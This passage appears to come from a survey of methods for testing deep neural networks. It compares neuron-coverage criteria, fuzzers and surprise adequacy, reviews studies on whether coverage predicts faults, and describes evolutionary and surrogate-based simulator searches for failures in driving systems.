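$$\text{KMNCov}(T,k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{S_i^n : \text{out}(n,x) \in S_i^n \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{k\,|N|}$$

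In the pedestrian example, suppose that every neuron's output ranged from 0 to 1 in training and that $k = 4$. Images A and B reach five of the 16 sections. Image C reaches two more, one for neuron 1 and one for neuron 4. Coverage rises from 31% to 44%, so this criterion would keep the failing image that neuron coverage discards.

Ma and colleagues defined several other criteria. Each neuron has two regions outside its training range, one above its highest training output and one below its lowest. *Neuron boundary coverage* is the share of these regions that the tests have reached. *Strong neuron activation coverage* counts only the upper regions. *Top-k neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that have been among the $k$ most active in their layer on at least one test.

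Ma and colleagues measured the coverage of ordinary test images, then added an equal number of *adversarial examples*, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, and measured again. On a network with 148 neurons, one set of adversarial MNIST images raised k-multisection coverage from 39.7% to 52.3% and boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%. They concluded that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of finding defects, although the experiment did not search for failures.

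However, the second set had 20,000 images and the first only 10,000, and adding images can never reduce coverage but can raise it substantially. If outputs fell at random into 10,000 equally likely sections, the number Ma and colleagues used, 10,000 images would reach about 63% of them and 20,000 about 86%, whether or not any image caused an error. Adding another 10,000 ordinary images to the first set would have shown how much of the rise came from size alone.

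Boundary coverage is harder to raise by adding more images, but how much it rose with adversarial examples varied with the attack. On VGG-19, a large network for classifying photographs, it rose from 2.8% to 8.7% with the *fast gradient sign method*, which changes all the pixels in one step. It rose only to 2.9% with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. This suggests that boundary coverage depends more on how strongly an image has been altered than on whether the network misclassifies it.

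Very fine criteria have the opposite problem, because nearly every image counts as new and a search cannot use the measure to choose between them. Ma and colleagues also counted distinct patterns of top-k neurons across all layers, and 5,000 ordinary photographs produced 4,999 patterns in VGG-19.

### Fuzzing loops

Odena and Goodfellow adapted coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks in their tool, TensorFuzz. It selects a stored input, favouring recent ones, adds random noise and runs the network on it. TensorFuzz reports the noisy input if the network does something the tester has defined as an error, and stores it if it produces new coverage.

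TensorFuzz records the outputs of one or more layers as a list of numbers instead of counting neurons. It then finds the closest list among those of the stored inputs. If the distance between the two lists is greater than a chosen limit, the new input adds coverage. In the pedestrian example, image B is 0.62 from image A, while image C is 0.36 from A and 0.58 from B. A limit of 0.5 would keep B and discard C, and a limit of 0.3 would keep both. The tester therefore has to find a limit that keeps some new inputs without keeping almost all of them.

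Odena and Goodfellow did compare TensorFuzz with random search. In their first experiment, they deliberately built a digit classifier with unsafe arithmetic, so that some inputs produced an invalid number. TensorFuzz found such an input in all ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

The second experiment looked for images on which a network and a lower-precision copy of it disagreed. Engineers often reduce precision to fit a network onto a phone or an embedded computer. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 MNIST test images, but for about 70% of its starting images, TensorFuzz found a nearby image on which they disagreed. Random search with the same number of changes found none. In a third experiment, both methods ran for 24 hours on a small language model. TensorFuzz got the model to produce six of ten forbidden words, and random search got one.

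This is the best evidence for guidance among the inventors' experiments, but it concerns invalid numbers and differences in precision, not pedestrians or road signs. It also doesn't show why the fuzzer did better. The fuzzer stores altered images and alters them again, so accumulated changes alone might explain the result. A version that stored altered images at random would have shown whether choosing them by coverage mattered.

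*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) used a similar loop to look for misclassifications and limited how far an image may change. The tool may shift, scale, shear or rotate an image only once, because repeated distortions are more likely to make it unrecognisable. It may alter brightness, contrast, blur and noise repeatedly if it changes either a small share of the pixels by any amount or more of them by a limited amount. A test counts as a failure if the network classified the original correctly but gives a different answer for the altered image. Requiring the same answer for both images is also a metamorphic relation, and it assumes that these limits preserve the correct label.

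Xie and colleagues ran the tool for 24 hours on each of seven networks with each of six criteria. The criteria included *bottom-k coverage*, which counts neurons that have been among the least active in their layer. The table gives the average coverage across the networks and the total number of failing images:

| Criterion used for guidance | Coverage of the initial images | Coverage after fuzzing | Failing images |
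|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 28.3% | 33.9% | 19,500 |
| K-multisection | 28.8% | 75.8% | 34,600 |
| Boundary | 0.4% | 10.8% | 49,000 |
| Strong activation | 0.2% | 12.3% | 49,400 |
| Top-k | 41.4% | 45.6% | 49,500 |
| Bottom-k | 28.2% | 32.2% | 54,200 |

A larger gain in coverage did not mean more failures. K-multisection coverage rose by 47 percentage points but led to fewer failures than four of the other criteria, while bottom-k coverage rose by only four points and led to the most. The criteria measure different things, so their percentage points are not equivalent, but a tester could not have used the gains in coverage to choose the criterion that led to the most failures.

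The comparison lacks a version of the fuzzer that ignores coverage, and one result suggests why this matters. On the ResNet-20 network, the fuzzer found no failures when guided by neuron coverage, but at least 6,100 when guided by each of the other criteria. Xie and colleagues explain that after 24 batches no new image increased neuron coverage, so the tool stopped storing altered images and could apply only one further change to those it already had. A single change within their limits was rarely enough to cause an error. The other criteria may have done better simply because they let the fuzzer keep more images and accumulate more changes, rather than because they identified promising images.

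### Distance from the training data

Kim (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, measured the *surprise* of each test input, which is the difference between the network's behaviour on that input and its behaviour on the training data. In Kim's view, a good test input is surprising enough but not too surprising. An image of a pedestrian in an unusual coat may reveal a weakness relevant to driving, while an image of random noise is very surprising but irrelevant.

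Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to calculate surprise. One uses the density of the training activations to estimate how likely the network is to have seen a similar input. The other measures the distance between the input's activations and those of training examples. To turn surprise into a coverage criterion, the tester divides its range into intervals and checks how many the test set has reached. TensorFuzz also measures distances between activations, but it compares an input with earlier tests, so its measure changes as testing proceeds. An input's surprise changes only if the network or its training data changes.

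Kim's main reported result is that retraining on inputs selected for their surprise improved accuracy against adversarial examples by up to 77.5%. This is evidence that surprise can help to choose training data, at least in the most favourable case. To learn whether it helps to find failures, a tester would need to compare the errors among images selected for surprise with those among an equal number selected at random. Zhang and colleagues also considered it an open question whether surprise reveals where a model's behaviour changes.

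### Separating coverage from the rest of the tool

Each of these tools combines a way of altering images, an oracle and a rule for deciding which images to pursue. Finding thousands of misclassifications shows that the combination works on the chosen networks, provided that the original labels are still correct for the altered images. But the same alterations and oracle might have found as many failures without using coverage, so the result cannot show that coverage was responsible.

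A fair test of coverage guidance would run two versions of the tool with the same seeds, permitted alterations and number of network runs. One version would store images that raise coverage, and the other would store the same number of images chosen at random. For a gradient method such as DeepXplore, setting $\lambda_2$ to zero removes the coverage term and changes nothing else. In the inventors' trials, this increased the number of disagreements. Independent studies later examined more directly whether neuron coverage correlates with failures.

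The other parts of the tools do not depend on the answer. Engineers can apply differential and metamorphic oracles to images from any source, including randomly altered ones. Surprise can also help engineers decide which images to label, and *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (2021) cites an industrial case study of this for autonomous driving.

Researchers have also continued to work on the fuzzing loop. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites TensorFuzz and, like DeepHunter, fuzzes inputs in batches. Outside neural networks, adaptive random testing also favors inputs unlike earlier ones, and Biagiola and colleagues published a faster form of it in 2025.

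## Independent studies of whether neuron coverage tracks failures

Testers could use a coverage figure to judge a test set, to guide a search for failures, or to decide when to stop testing. Evidence that it works for one use does not show that it works for the others. For example, a score with no maximum might guide a search well but could not show that testing is complete. The independent studies mostly cover the first two uses, and they mainly test small image classifiers rather than the detectors and steering networks used in cars.

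### Coverage as a measure of test quality

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They retrained each classifier separately on adversarial examples from each of three attack methods, producing another 75 networks. They then ran the standard test images through all 100 networks and compared eight coverage measures with two estimates of robustness. The CLEVER score estimates how large a change to an image the network can withstand before its answer may change, and the Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on how quickly the output can change with the input.

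The study measured correlation with Kendall's tau, which is the share of network pairs in which the network with higher coverage is also more robust, minus the share in which it is less robust. For neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, tau lay between −0.16 and −0.29, so the network with higher coverage was less robust in about 58% to 65% of pairs, ignoring ties. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Only strong activation coverage had a positive correlation with the CLEVER score, and it was weak and limited to CIFAR-10.

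A high coverage figure is therefore no sign that a network is robust. But Dong and colleagues used the same test images for every network, so they compared networks, not test sets. Their result doesn't show whether a test set with higher coverage would find more failures in the same network. The correlations also varied with the type of network, and the GoogLeNet family often showed the opposite correlation to the others.

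Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, compared test sets on the same network. They used six pairings of a network with a dataset, and drew 60 random sets of test images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They measured each set's coverage and counted the distinct faults it revealed. All the images were ordinary, not adversarial examples.

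To count distinct faults in a network, Aghababaeyan and colleagues assumed that similar mistakes have the same cause:

1. Collect all the training and test images that the network misclassifies.
2. Describe each image by 512 features taken from VGG-16, a separate network trained on photographs. Add the correct class and the class that the network chose.
3. Compress these numbers into fewer dimensions, and group the images that lie close together.
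4. Discard images that belong to no group, and count each remaining group as one fault.

For one digit classifier, 9,270 misclassified images formed 85 groups. By this count, a test set with 20 misclassified images from the same group reveals one fault, while a set with five misclassified images from five different groups reveals five.

To check the grouping, they took the ten largest groups for each of two networks, retrained the network on 85% of the images in one group, and tested it on the remaining images in that group and on images in other groups. The original networks had misclassified all of these images. After retraining, the two networks correctly classified an average of 67% and 69% of the held-out images from the same group, but only 28% and 30% of the images in other groups. This supports the assumption that the groups have different causes. The improvement on other groups suggests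 that some causes overlap, so the number of faults is approximate.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues then compared coverage with *input diversity*, which depends only on the images. Their best measure, *geometric diversity*, describes each image by its VGG-16 features and calculates

$$G(S) = \det(VV^{T})$$

where each row of $V$ holds the features of one image in the set $S$. The result is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. With only two features, the images (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. If the second image is (0.9, 0.1) instead, the two nearly coincide and the diversity falls to 0.01. Duplicates give zero. This is a black-box measure, and the tester doesn't even need to run the network under test.

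The researchers used Spearman's correlation, which compares the ranking of the 60 sets by coverage or diversity with their ranking by number of faults. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. For four of the six pairings, the table shows the lowest, median and highest of the 20 correlations (four pairings at five sizes):

| Measure | Lowest | Median | Highest |
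|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Top-k coverage | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| K-multisection coverage | −0.13 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Neuron coverage | −0.22 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Boundary coverage | −0.30 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

Diversity correlated with faults every time, while the correlations for neuron coverage were positive in some cases and negative in others, and significant in only two of 20. Diversity is still a weak predictor, since a correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ranking. Top-k coverage also did better than diversity on one CIFAR-10 network at two of the five sizes.

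The design may have favored diversity, because both the diversity measure and the groups of mistakes rely on VGG-16 features. To check for a related problem, Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped all the images, both correctly and incorrectly classified, and found that the number of groups in a test set did not predict the number of faults. This makes it less likely that the diversity measure simply counts groups, but the shared features could still have affected the results in other ways. In preliminary experiments that counted misclassified images instead of groups, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with failures.

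Random test sets of the same size also tend to have similar coverage. Coverage might still distinguish sets that differ more, such as a set of daytime photographs and one that includes fog and darkness. The experiment shows that coverage helps little in choosing between random samples from the same collection.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which coverage correlated with the number of misclassified images when the test sets contained adversarial examples, but not when they contained only natural images. This is likely because adversarial changes push neurons to unusual values, which raises coverage, and separately cause errors. If one set of road images is 10% adversarial and another is 50%, the second will probably have both higher coverage and more errors, even if coverage cannot predict which pedestrians the detector misses in natural images.

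### Coverage as a guide for a search

Setting DeepXplore's coverage term to zero increased the number of disagreements it found. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) made a similar comparison by adding a term that rewards neuron coverage to a stronger attack, *projected gradient descent* (PGD). PGD starts from a slightly altered copy of an image and repeatedly changes its pixels, within a fixed limit, in the direction that most increases the network's error.

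According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022), adding the coverage term made the attack worse at producing adversarial examples. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) reports that pursuing coverage could produce less natural images, and that coverage sometimes correlated negatively with fault detection. Comparing the attack with and without the coverage term gives more direct evidence about guidance than comparing two different tools, because only that term changes.

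In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared projected gradient descent (PGD) with DeepHunter, a fuzzer that keeps altered images if they raise coverage. PGD exposed more failures. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 13 pairings of networks and datasets. They added satellite photographs, which have a higher resolution than the other images, and a second gradient method, the fast gradient sign method, which needs much less computation than PGD.

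They confirmed that the gradient methods caused significantly more misclassifications than the coverage-driven ones. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good, was below 0.001. They also split DeepHunter into two versions. One could only change brightness, contrast and individual pixels or add noise, and the other could only shift, scale, shear, rotate or blur the image. The two versions did not differ significantly in how many failures they caused (p = 0.45), so the choice of alterations does not seem to explain DeepHunter's disadvantage.

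Gradient methods predictably did better than coverage guidance, because PGD searches directly for a wrong answer, while DeepHunter searches for unusual activations and finds wrong answers along the way. Both need access to the network's internals, so an engineer who only wants misclassified images has little reason to choose coverage. But neither study ran a version of DeepHunter that ignores coverage, so they don't show whether coverage guidance does better or worse than no guidance.

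### Retraining on the images that coverage finds

Yan and colleagues tested whether images selected for coverage make better training data, and found that the network's quality did not improve in step with coverage. They split the training images into several parts and altered one part at a time. They added each altered image that the network misclassified and that raised coverage to the training data, producing a series of training sets that grew in both size and coverage. They then retrained the original network on each set and measured its quality, for instance by how often adversarial examples caused errors and by its confidence in its wrong answers.

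Yang and colleagues obtained the same result, since none of their quality measures rose or fell steadily. Steady improvement is a strict requirement, however, because a measure that improved overall but worsened once or twice would also fail it.

They therefore ran a more informative comparison between two series of networks, one retrained on misclassified images that raised coverage and the other on misclassified images that did not. They used the latest retrained network, not the original, to alter images and measure coverage, because engineers also test each new version of a product. The two series did not differ significantly on any of the 11 quality measures, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487.

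This is close to the controlled test that the inventors' experiments lacked, because both series used the same kinds of alteration and differed only in coverage. But it measures how useful the images are as training data, not how many failures each rule would find. Two of the 11 p-values were also just under 0.08, so a larger experiment might find a small difference in usefulness between the two kinds of image.

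For each retrained network, Dong and colleagues measured how much the adversarial examples had raised the coverage of the test set and how much more robust the network had become. They found no correlation between the two, except for a negative one between top-k coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10. They suggest that retraining, unlike fixing a bug, can produce what is effectively a new network with different weaknesses.

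Coverage-driven tools appear to find different failures from those that gradient methods find. Yan and colleagues found that retraining a network on images from PGD, a gradient method, did little to protect it against images from DeepHunter, a coverage-driven tool, and sometimes made it more vulnerable. In Yang and colleagues' replication, retraining with gradient methods significantly reduced accuracy on DeepHunter's images (p = 0.024). Retraining on DeepHunter's images did not repair the failures that gradient methods found. Both kinds of retraining also made the networks less accurate on ordinary images.

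Yan and colleagues thought the reason was that DeepHunter can rotate and blur images, while gradient methods cannot. But Yang and colleagues found that retraining with gradient methods protected networks no better against the DeepHunter version that only changed brightness, contrast and pixels or added noise. A pedestrian detector hardened against PGD may therefore still fail on a darker image.

Coverage may not be the reason DeepHunter found these additional failures. Darkening a whole image differs from changing each pixel by a small, separately chosen amount, so random darkening might expose the same failures.

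### Neural Coverage and its critics

Yuan and colleagues (2023) argued in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* that the existing criteria were badly designed, and proposed eight requirements for a better one. The criterion should describe each neuron's continuous output precisely, without thresholds. It should reflect correlations between neurons, the distribution of outputs within each layer, and the density of that distribution. It should be able to use knowledge from the training data, run as matrix operations on modern hardware, and update efficiently as new tests arrive. It should also have no settings for the tester to choose.

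Their criterion, *Neural Coverage*, measures how widely the outputs of a layer vary across the test set and how they vary together. For a layer $l$ with $m_l$ neurons, it adds up the absolute covariances of all pairs of neurons, including each neuron's covariance with itself (its variance), and divides by the number of pairs. It then adds up the layers:

$$\text{NLC} = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |\text{cov}(n_i, n_j)|$$

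In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, Neural Coverage did better than other criteria both at ranking test sets and at guiding the alteration of images. Kim and colleagues accept the design of the guidance experiment. Their objections concern the formula and the ranking of test sets. (Jinhan Kim, the first author of this critique, also proposed surprise adequacy, a rival measure.)

One objection to Neural Coverage is that it is not *monotonic*, as a coverage criterion should be. A criterion $f$ is monotonic if adding tests never lowers it, so $f(X) \le f(Y)$ whenever every test in $X$ is also in $Y$. Kim and colleagues give the example of a single neuron whose outputs on two tests are +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The score falls even though the added tests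 may include important borderline cases.

The same thing happens in the four-neuron pedestrian detector if all four neurons belong to one layer. The images of the pedestrian in daylight and at dusk give a Neural Coverage of 0.0127. Adding the image of the half-hidden pedestrian, which the detector misses, reduces it to 0.0108. The main reason is that the third neuron responds to this image much as it did to the daylight one, so its outputs become less spread out on average.

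Yuan and colleagues' solution is to update the score only when a new test increases it, and to ignore the test otherwise. The score then never falls, but it depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of ±10 come first, the tester ignores the ±5 tests and the score stays at 100. If the ±5 tests come first, they raise the score from 0 to 25, and the ±10 tests raise it to 62.5, which is 37.5% lower for the same four tests.

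Kim and colleagues measured the effect of order by shuffling the standard test images 20 times for each of three networks on two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest. On ImageNet, whose photographs are more complex, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. A 5% difference between the scores of two test sets may therefore be due to order. Order does not affect criteria such as neuron coverage, which mark items on a list as covered, because no test can unmark an item.

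The formula also loses information about the correlations it is meant to capture. Kim and colleagues compare two layers of three neurons, in which every neuron has a variance of 4. In one layer, neuron 2 has a covariance of 1 with each of the others. In the other, neurons 1 and 3 have a covariance of 2, and neuron 2 is independent. The absolute values of the entries in each covariance matrix add up to 16, so Neural Coverage is the same for both layers.

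Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead, which is 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second. Like geometric diversity, it measures a kind of volume, but it uses neurons' outputs instead of image features. It takes more computation, and they acknowledge that it would not solve the other problems. It would also be zero whenever even one neuron gave the same output on every test.

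Adding up the layers also creates an imbalance. In every case examined, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total. Later layers may well matter more, but a tester who looks only at the total would hardly notice a change in the earlier layers.

### The dispute over which test set is better

Yuan and colleagues checked whether a criterion gave a higher score to the clearly better of two test sets. In their diversity experiment, the better set was 10,000 ordinary test images, and the worse sets contained either 10,000 or 100,000 noisy copies of only 100 images. They argued that any good criterion should score the ordinary images highest, and the larger set of copies above the smaller one.

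Kim and colleagues argue that this ranking, though intuitive, depends on how one measures diversity. They compared histograms of the neurons' outputs, using a measure of divergence that is zero for identical histograms. Noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images diverged from the full test set by only 0.00006 on average. Copies of 100 images that were all similar to one another diverged by 0.011, nearly 200 times as much. By this measure, 100 varied images can represent most of the network's behavior on 10,000. The copies still aren't necessarily as good a test set, because a rare failure may involve an image that is not among the 100 and barely affects the histogram.

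Yuan and colleagues also ranked test sets by their ability to reveal faults, using adversarial examples as the faults. They expected sets of successful adversarial examples to score higher than ordinary test images, and under many existing criteria they did. They then altered 1,000 test images in the same way, but without changing the network's answers. Since this set was small and caused no new errors, they ranked it below the 10,000 ordinary images. Only Neural Coverage produced the same ranking. They concluded that the other criteria respond to unusual pixels rather than faults.

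Kim and colleagues reply that high coverage is different from the power to reveal faults. A test set of only extreme cases may expose many failures and still leave most normal situations untested. They also argue that alterations that leave the network's answer unchanged can be useful, because they move images closer to the point where the answer changes. Their experiment used 101 *mutants*, copies of a network with faults deliberately added to imitate developers' mistakes. Ordinary test images detected 44 mutants, and altered images with unchanged answers detected 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it undermines the assumption that they are clearly worse.

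The objection also applies to much of the earlier evidence, both for and against coverage. DeepGauge treated higher coverage on adversarial examples as a good sign, while the studies led by Dong, Yan and Yang measured a network's quality largely by its resistance to such examples. An emergency-braking system is more likely to encounter an unusual coat or a partly hidden child than an image that someone has altered pixel by pixel. Kim and colleagues recommend testing criteria on real or deliberately introduced faults rather than adversarial examples. If test sets must be ranked, they propose a series in which each set contains the previous one, which avoids having to judge which of two unrelated sets is better.

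### When to stop

A tester who stops at 100% neuron coverage may stop too early. The malicious-PDF detectors in the DeepXplore experiments still made errors at full coverage.

Neural Coverage has no maximum. Yuan and colleagues advise developers to raise it as far as they can, but Kim and colleagues object that this gives no indication of when to stop. They attribute the problem to Yuan and colleagues' requirements for the measure, which rule out both thresholds and settings. A coverage percentage requires a finite list of things to cover, and making such a list from continuous outputs means dividing them at chosen points. Kim and colleagues think a continuous measure based on volume might at least be monotonic and independent of order, though it could take a lot of computation and be hard to interpret.

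Geometric diversity would not help a tester decide when to stop either, because it has no natural target and becomes zero once a test set has more images than features. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used it only to compare sets of equal size.

*Input Distribution Coverage* (2023), by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, returns to measuring coverage against a list, in this case a list of feature combinations. A second network describes each input by a small number of learned features, and the method measures how many combinations of those features the tests include. Extra tests therefore cannot lower the score. Kim and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. A high score would still not show how often the system fails, because a detector can find one pedestrian and miss another even if both have the same combination of features.

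None of these studies tested a stopping rule directly, by ending many test campaigns at a chosen level of coverage and then measuring how often each network failed on fresh images. The correlations give little reason to expect a stopping rule based on neuron coverage to work, since random test sets with higher coverage did not reliably reveal more faults.

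## Simulator experiments with evolutionary search

Evolutionary search in a simulator is usually guided by what happens to the vehicle, such as how close it came to a pedestrian, rather than by measures of a network's internal activity, such as neuron coverage. This black-box method can test a detector, a planner and the brakes together.

### One search, step by step

In the braking example, a scenario consists of the pedestrian's speed and the trigger distance. The search tries to reduce the smallest distance between car and pedestrian, and to increase the car's speed at that moment. Real searches often keep 20 or more scenarios at a time, but three are enough to show the steps:

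1. *Sample* three scenarios at random, run them in the simulator and score them.
2. *Recombine* pairs of scenarios. Parents with values of (2.6 m/s, 24 m) and (1.5 m/s, 18 m) can produce a child with (2.6 m/s, 18 m).
3. *Mutate* some values by adding a small random number, which might change the child's speed to 2.5 m/s.
4. *Simulate* and score three such children.
5. *Archive* every failing scenario in a separate list, so that the search cannot lose it later.
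6. *Select* the best three of the six parents and children, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Suppose that the six scenarios at the selection step have these invented results:

| Scenario | Pedestrian's speed | Trigger distance | Smallest distance | Car's speed at that moment | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 m/s | 24 m | 1.5 m | 5 m/s | 1 |
| B | 2.4 m/s | 23 m | 1.7 m | 5.5 m/s | 1 |
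| C | 1.5 m/s | 18 m | 2.5 m | 12 m/s | 1 |
| D | 0.8 m/s | 12 m | 4.0 m | 14 m/s | 1 |
| E | 2.0 m/s | 32 m | 3.0 m | 2 m/s | 2 |
| F | 1.2 m/s | 45 m | 5.0 m | 1 m/s | 3 |

To combine the two scores into one, an engineer would have to decide how much distance an extra 1 m/s is worth. The best scenario is A if it is worth 0.1 m, C if it is worth 0.5 m, and D if it is worth 1 m.

NSGA-II, a widely used evolutionary algorithm, avoids this choice. One scenario *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. A dominates E because the car came closer and was moving faster in A. No scenario dominates A, B, C or D, so these four form the first front. Once they are removed, E forms the second front, and F forms the third after E is removed.

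The first front has four scenarios, but there are only three places. NSGA-II always keeps the two extremes, A and D. For B and C, it takes the gap between the two neighbouring scenarios on each score, divides it by the front's range on that score, and adds the two results. This gives 0.40 + 0.78 = 1.18 for B and 0.92 + 0.94 = 1.86 for C. The search drops B, which has the smaller total and is almost a duplicate of A.

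However, the method can use some of its simulation runs on harmless scenarios because they are extreme on one score. In D, for example, the car passes the pedestrian at 14 m/s, but she has barely left the kerb. With many scores, almost every scenario is the best at something, and the ranking stops being useful. *Many-objective* algorithms change the selection rule, for example by always keeping the best scenario for each score. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, used this approach to look for failures that arise when a car's functions interfere with one another.

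### Learning where the failures are

NSGA-II uses failing scenarios as parents but does not identify what they have in common. In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues added a decision tree to do this. They tested an industrial emergency-braking system in PreScan, a commercial simulator. Each scenario had five continuous variables, such as the pedestrian's speed and direction, and four discrete variables for rain or snow, fog, visibility and road shape. The discrete variables alone allow 11,242 combinations. Simulating each one once would take about 225 hours, at 1.2 minutes per simulation.

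Their algorithm, NSGAII-DT, alternates between searching and learning:

1. Run NSGA-II for a few generations.
2. Label every scenario simulated so far as a failure or not. A failure meant that the system was more than 50% certain of having detected a pedestrian in front of the car, but the car still hit the pedestrian at over 30 km/h.
3. Train a decision tree on these labels. The tree repeatedly divides the scenarios by one variable at a time, so that failures and passes separate as cleanly as possible.
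4. Start a new NSGA-II search inside each region where more than half of the scenarios failed, and return to step 2.

The tree needs no extra simulations because it learns from those the search has already run. In one example, 21% of the first 1,200 scenarios were failures. On curves with a radius of at least 10 m, the share was 41%, compared with 2% on all other roads. It rose to 51% for scenarios on these curves in which the pedestrian moved at 7.2 km/h or faster, and to 69% with a further condition on the pedestrian's direction. The resulting region covered a quarter of the input space. After 3,367 scenarios, the tree had identified three regions, each covering only 2% or 3% of the space, with failure shares of 63% to 83%. These shares are not failure probabilities, even for scenarios drawn uniformly from a region, because the search had selected many of the scenarios for their high scores.

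NSGAII-DT found 78% more distinct failing scenarios than NSGA-II without the tree. Three engineers at the system's supplier said the descriptions of the regions were understandable and helped them debug the system. The experiment does not show how much either search improves on random testing.

Concentrating on the worst regions can also neglect other regions where failures occur. In the example, the roads with a 2% share had already produced about a dozen failures, but the next round would run no tests there. An engineer who wants varied failures could reserve some tests for such regions.

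A decision tree can only draw boundaries parallel to the axes. If the car fails for certain combinations of pedestrian speed and trigger distance, the boundary of the failure region may be diagonal, and a tree can only approximate it in steps. *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (2024) replaces the tree with a support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues had chosen trees because engineers can read their conditions directly.

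Researchers still use NSGAII-DT. In *PerturbationDrive*, Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2026) apply it to lane-keeping, searching over the shape of the road and the type and strength of a disturbance to the camera image. The search needs the types to be in order, but types such as fog, blur and noise have no natural order. The researchers ran 2,450 simulations and ranked 49 types by how much each worsened the driving. The ranking comes from a single driving model, and a model with different weaknesses might need another order.

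### Spending less time in the simulator

A surrogate model predicts a test's result without running the simulator. For example, it could predict the smallest distance for 1,000 new braking scenarios in less than a second, so that the search simulates only the ten predicted to be most dangerous. As early as 2016, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues combined evolutionary search with neural-network surrogates in *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks*.

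If a surrogate wrongly predicts that a scenario is safe, the search may never check it. SAMOTA, which Fitash Ul Haq, Donghwan Shin and Lionel Briand presented in 2022, reduces this risk by simulating both the scenarios predicted to be most dangerous and those with the least certain predictions. It then updates the surrogates with the results. It uses many-objective search to look for violations of several safety requirements at once.

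In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) trained a surrogate on data left over from the tested systems' own training. These systems had learned by trial and error in a simulator, which produced thousands of labelled successes and failures. The tool, Indago, trains a classifier on these records and searches for situations that the classifier predicts are likely to cause failures. It uses the classifier's gradients to choose which value to change, such as the position of a parked car, and runs the system only on the situations with the highest predicted chance of failure.

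The experiments used a parking car, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car. Indago found 50% more failures than the baseline, and the failures were 78% more diverse on average. The baseline also used a classifier to predict failures, but applied it to many randomly generated situations, so the gain comes from using the classifier to guide a search. A limitation is that many training failures come from earlier, less capable versions of the system, which may have had different weaknesses from the final one.

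Another way to save time is to simulate only the dangerous part of a drive. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) start with drives that ended without a collision. Their tool, Foresee, looks for moments when another road user crossed or came close to the car's path. It extracts a few seconds around each moment, then changes the nearest road user's steering or replaces that road user with a different vehicle or pedestrian.

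The experiment used the CARLA simulator and two learned driving systems, InterFuser and TransFuser. The researchers took 103 collision-free routes for the first and 111 for the second, selected up to four moments per route and ran four altered versions of each. They repeated this three times. With ten-second clips, the average number of collisions was:

| Method of choosing moments | InterFuser | TransFuser |
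|---|---|---|
| Random | 33 | 21 |
| SelfOracle, which looks for unusual camera images | 65 | 23 |
| Foresee | 94 | 28 |

For InterFuser, Foresee found nearly three times as many collisions as random selection. For TransFuser, Foresee's advantage over random selection was very small compared with the variation between runs. Testing a clip around every second of every InterFuser route took about 43 days of simulation and revealed 233 collisions, about 60% of which Foresee had missed.

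Foresee can set another vehicle's steering to any value that CARLA accepts. The researchers regard the resulting scenarios as realistic because they stay within the simulator's limits, but this only means that the simulator can run them. If a neighbouring car suddenly swerves as far as it can, the tested car may be unable to avoid a collision, in which case the test reveals nothing about its software.

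### Finding different kinds of failure

Many failures can share a few causes. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and found 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests. They sorted these into 156 distinct cases and traced them to 15 root causes. When they corrected four of the causes, the failures these had produced disappeared. Apollo's planner is conventional code, but in a learned component, engineers may only be able to group failures by the conditions in which they occur.

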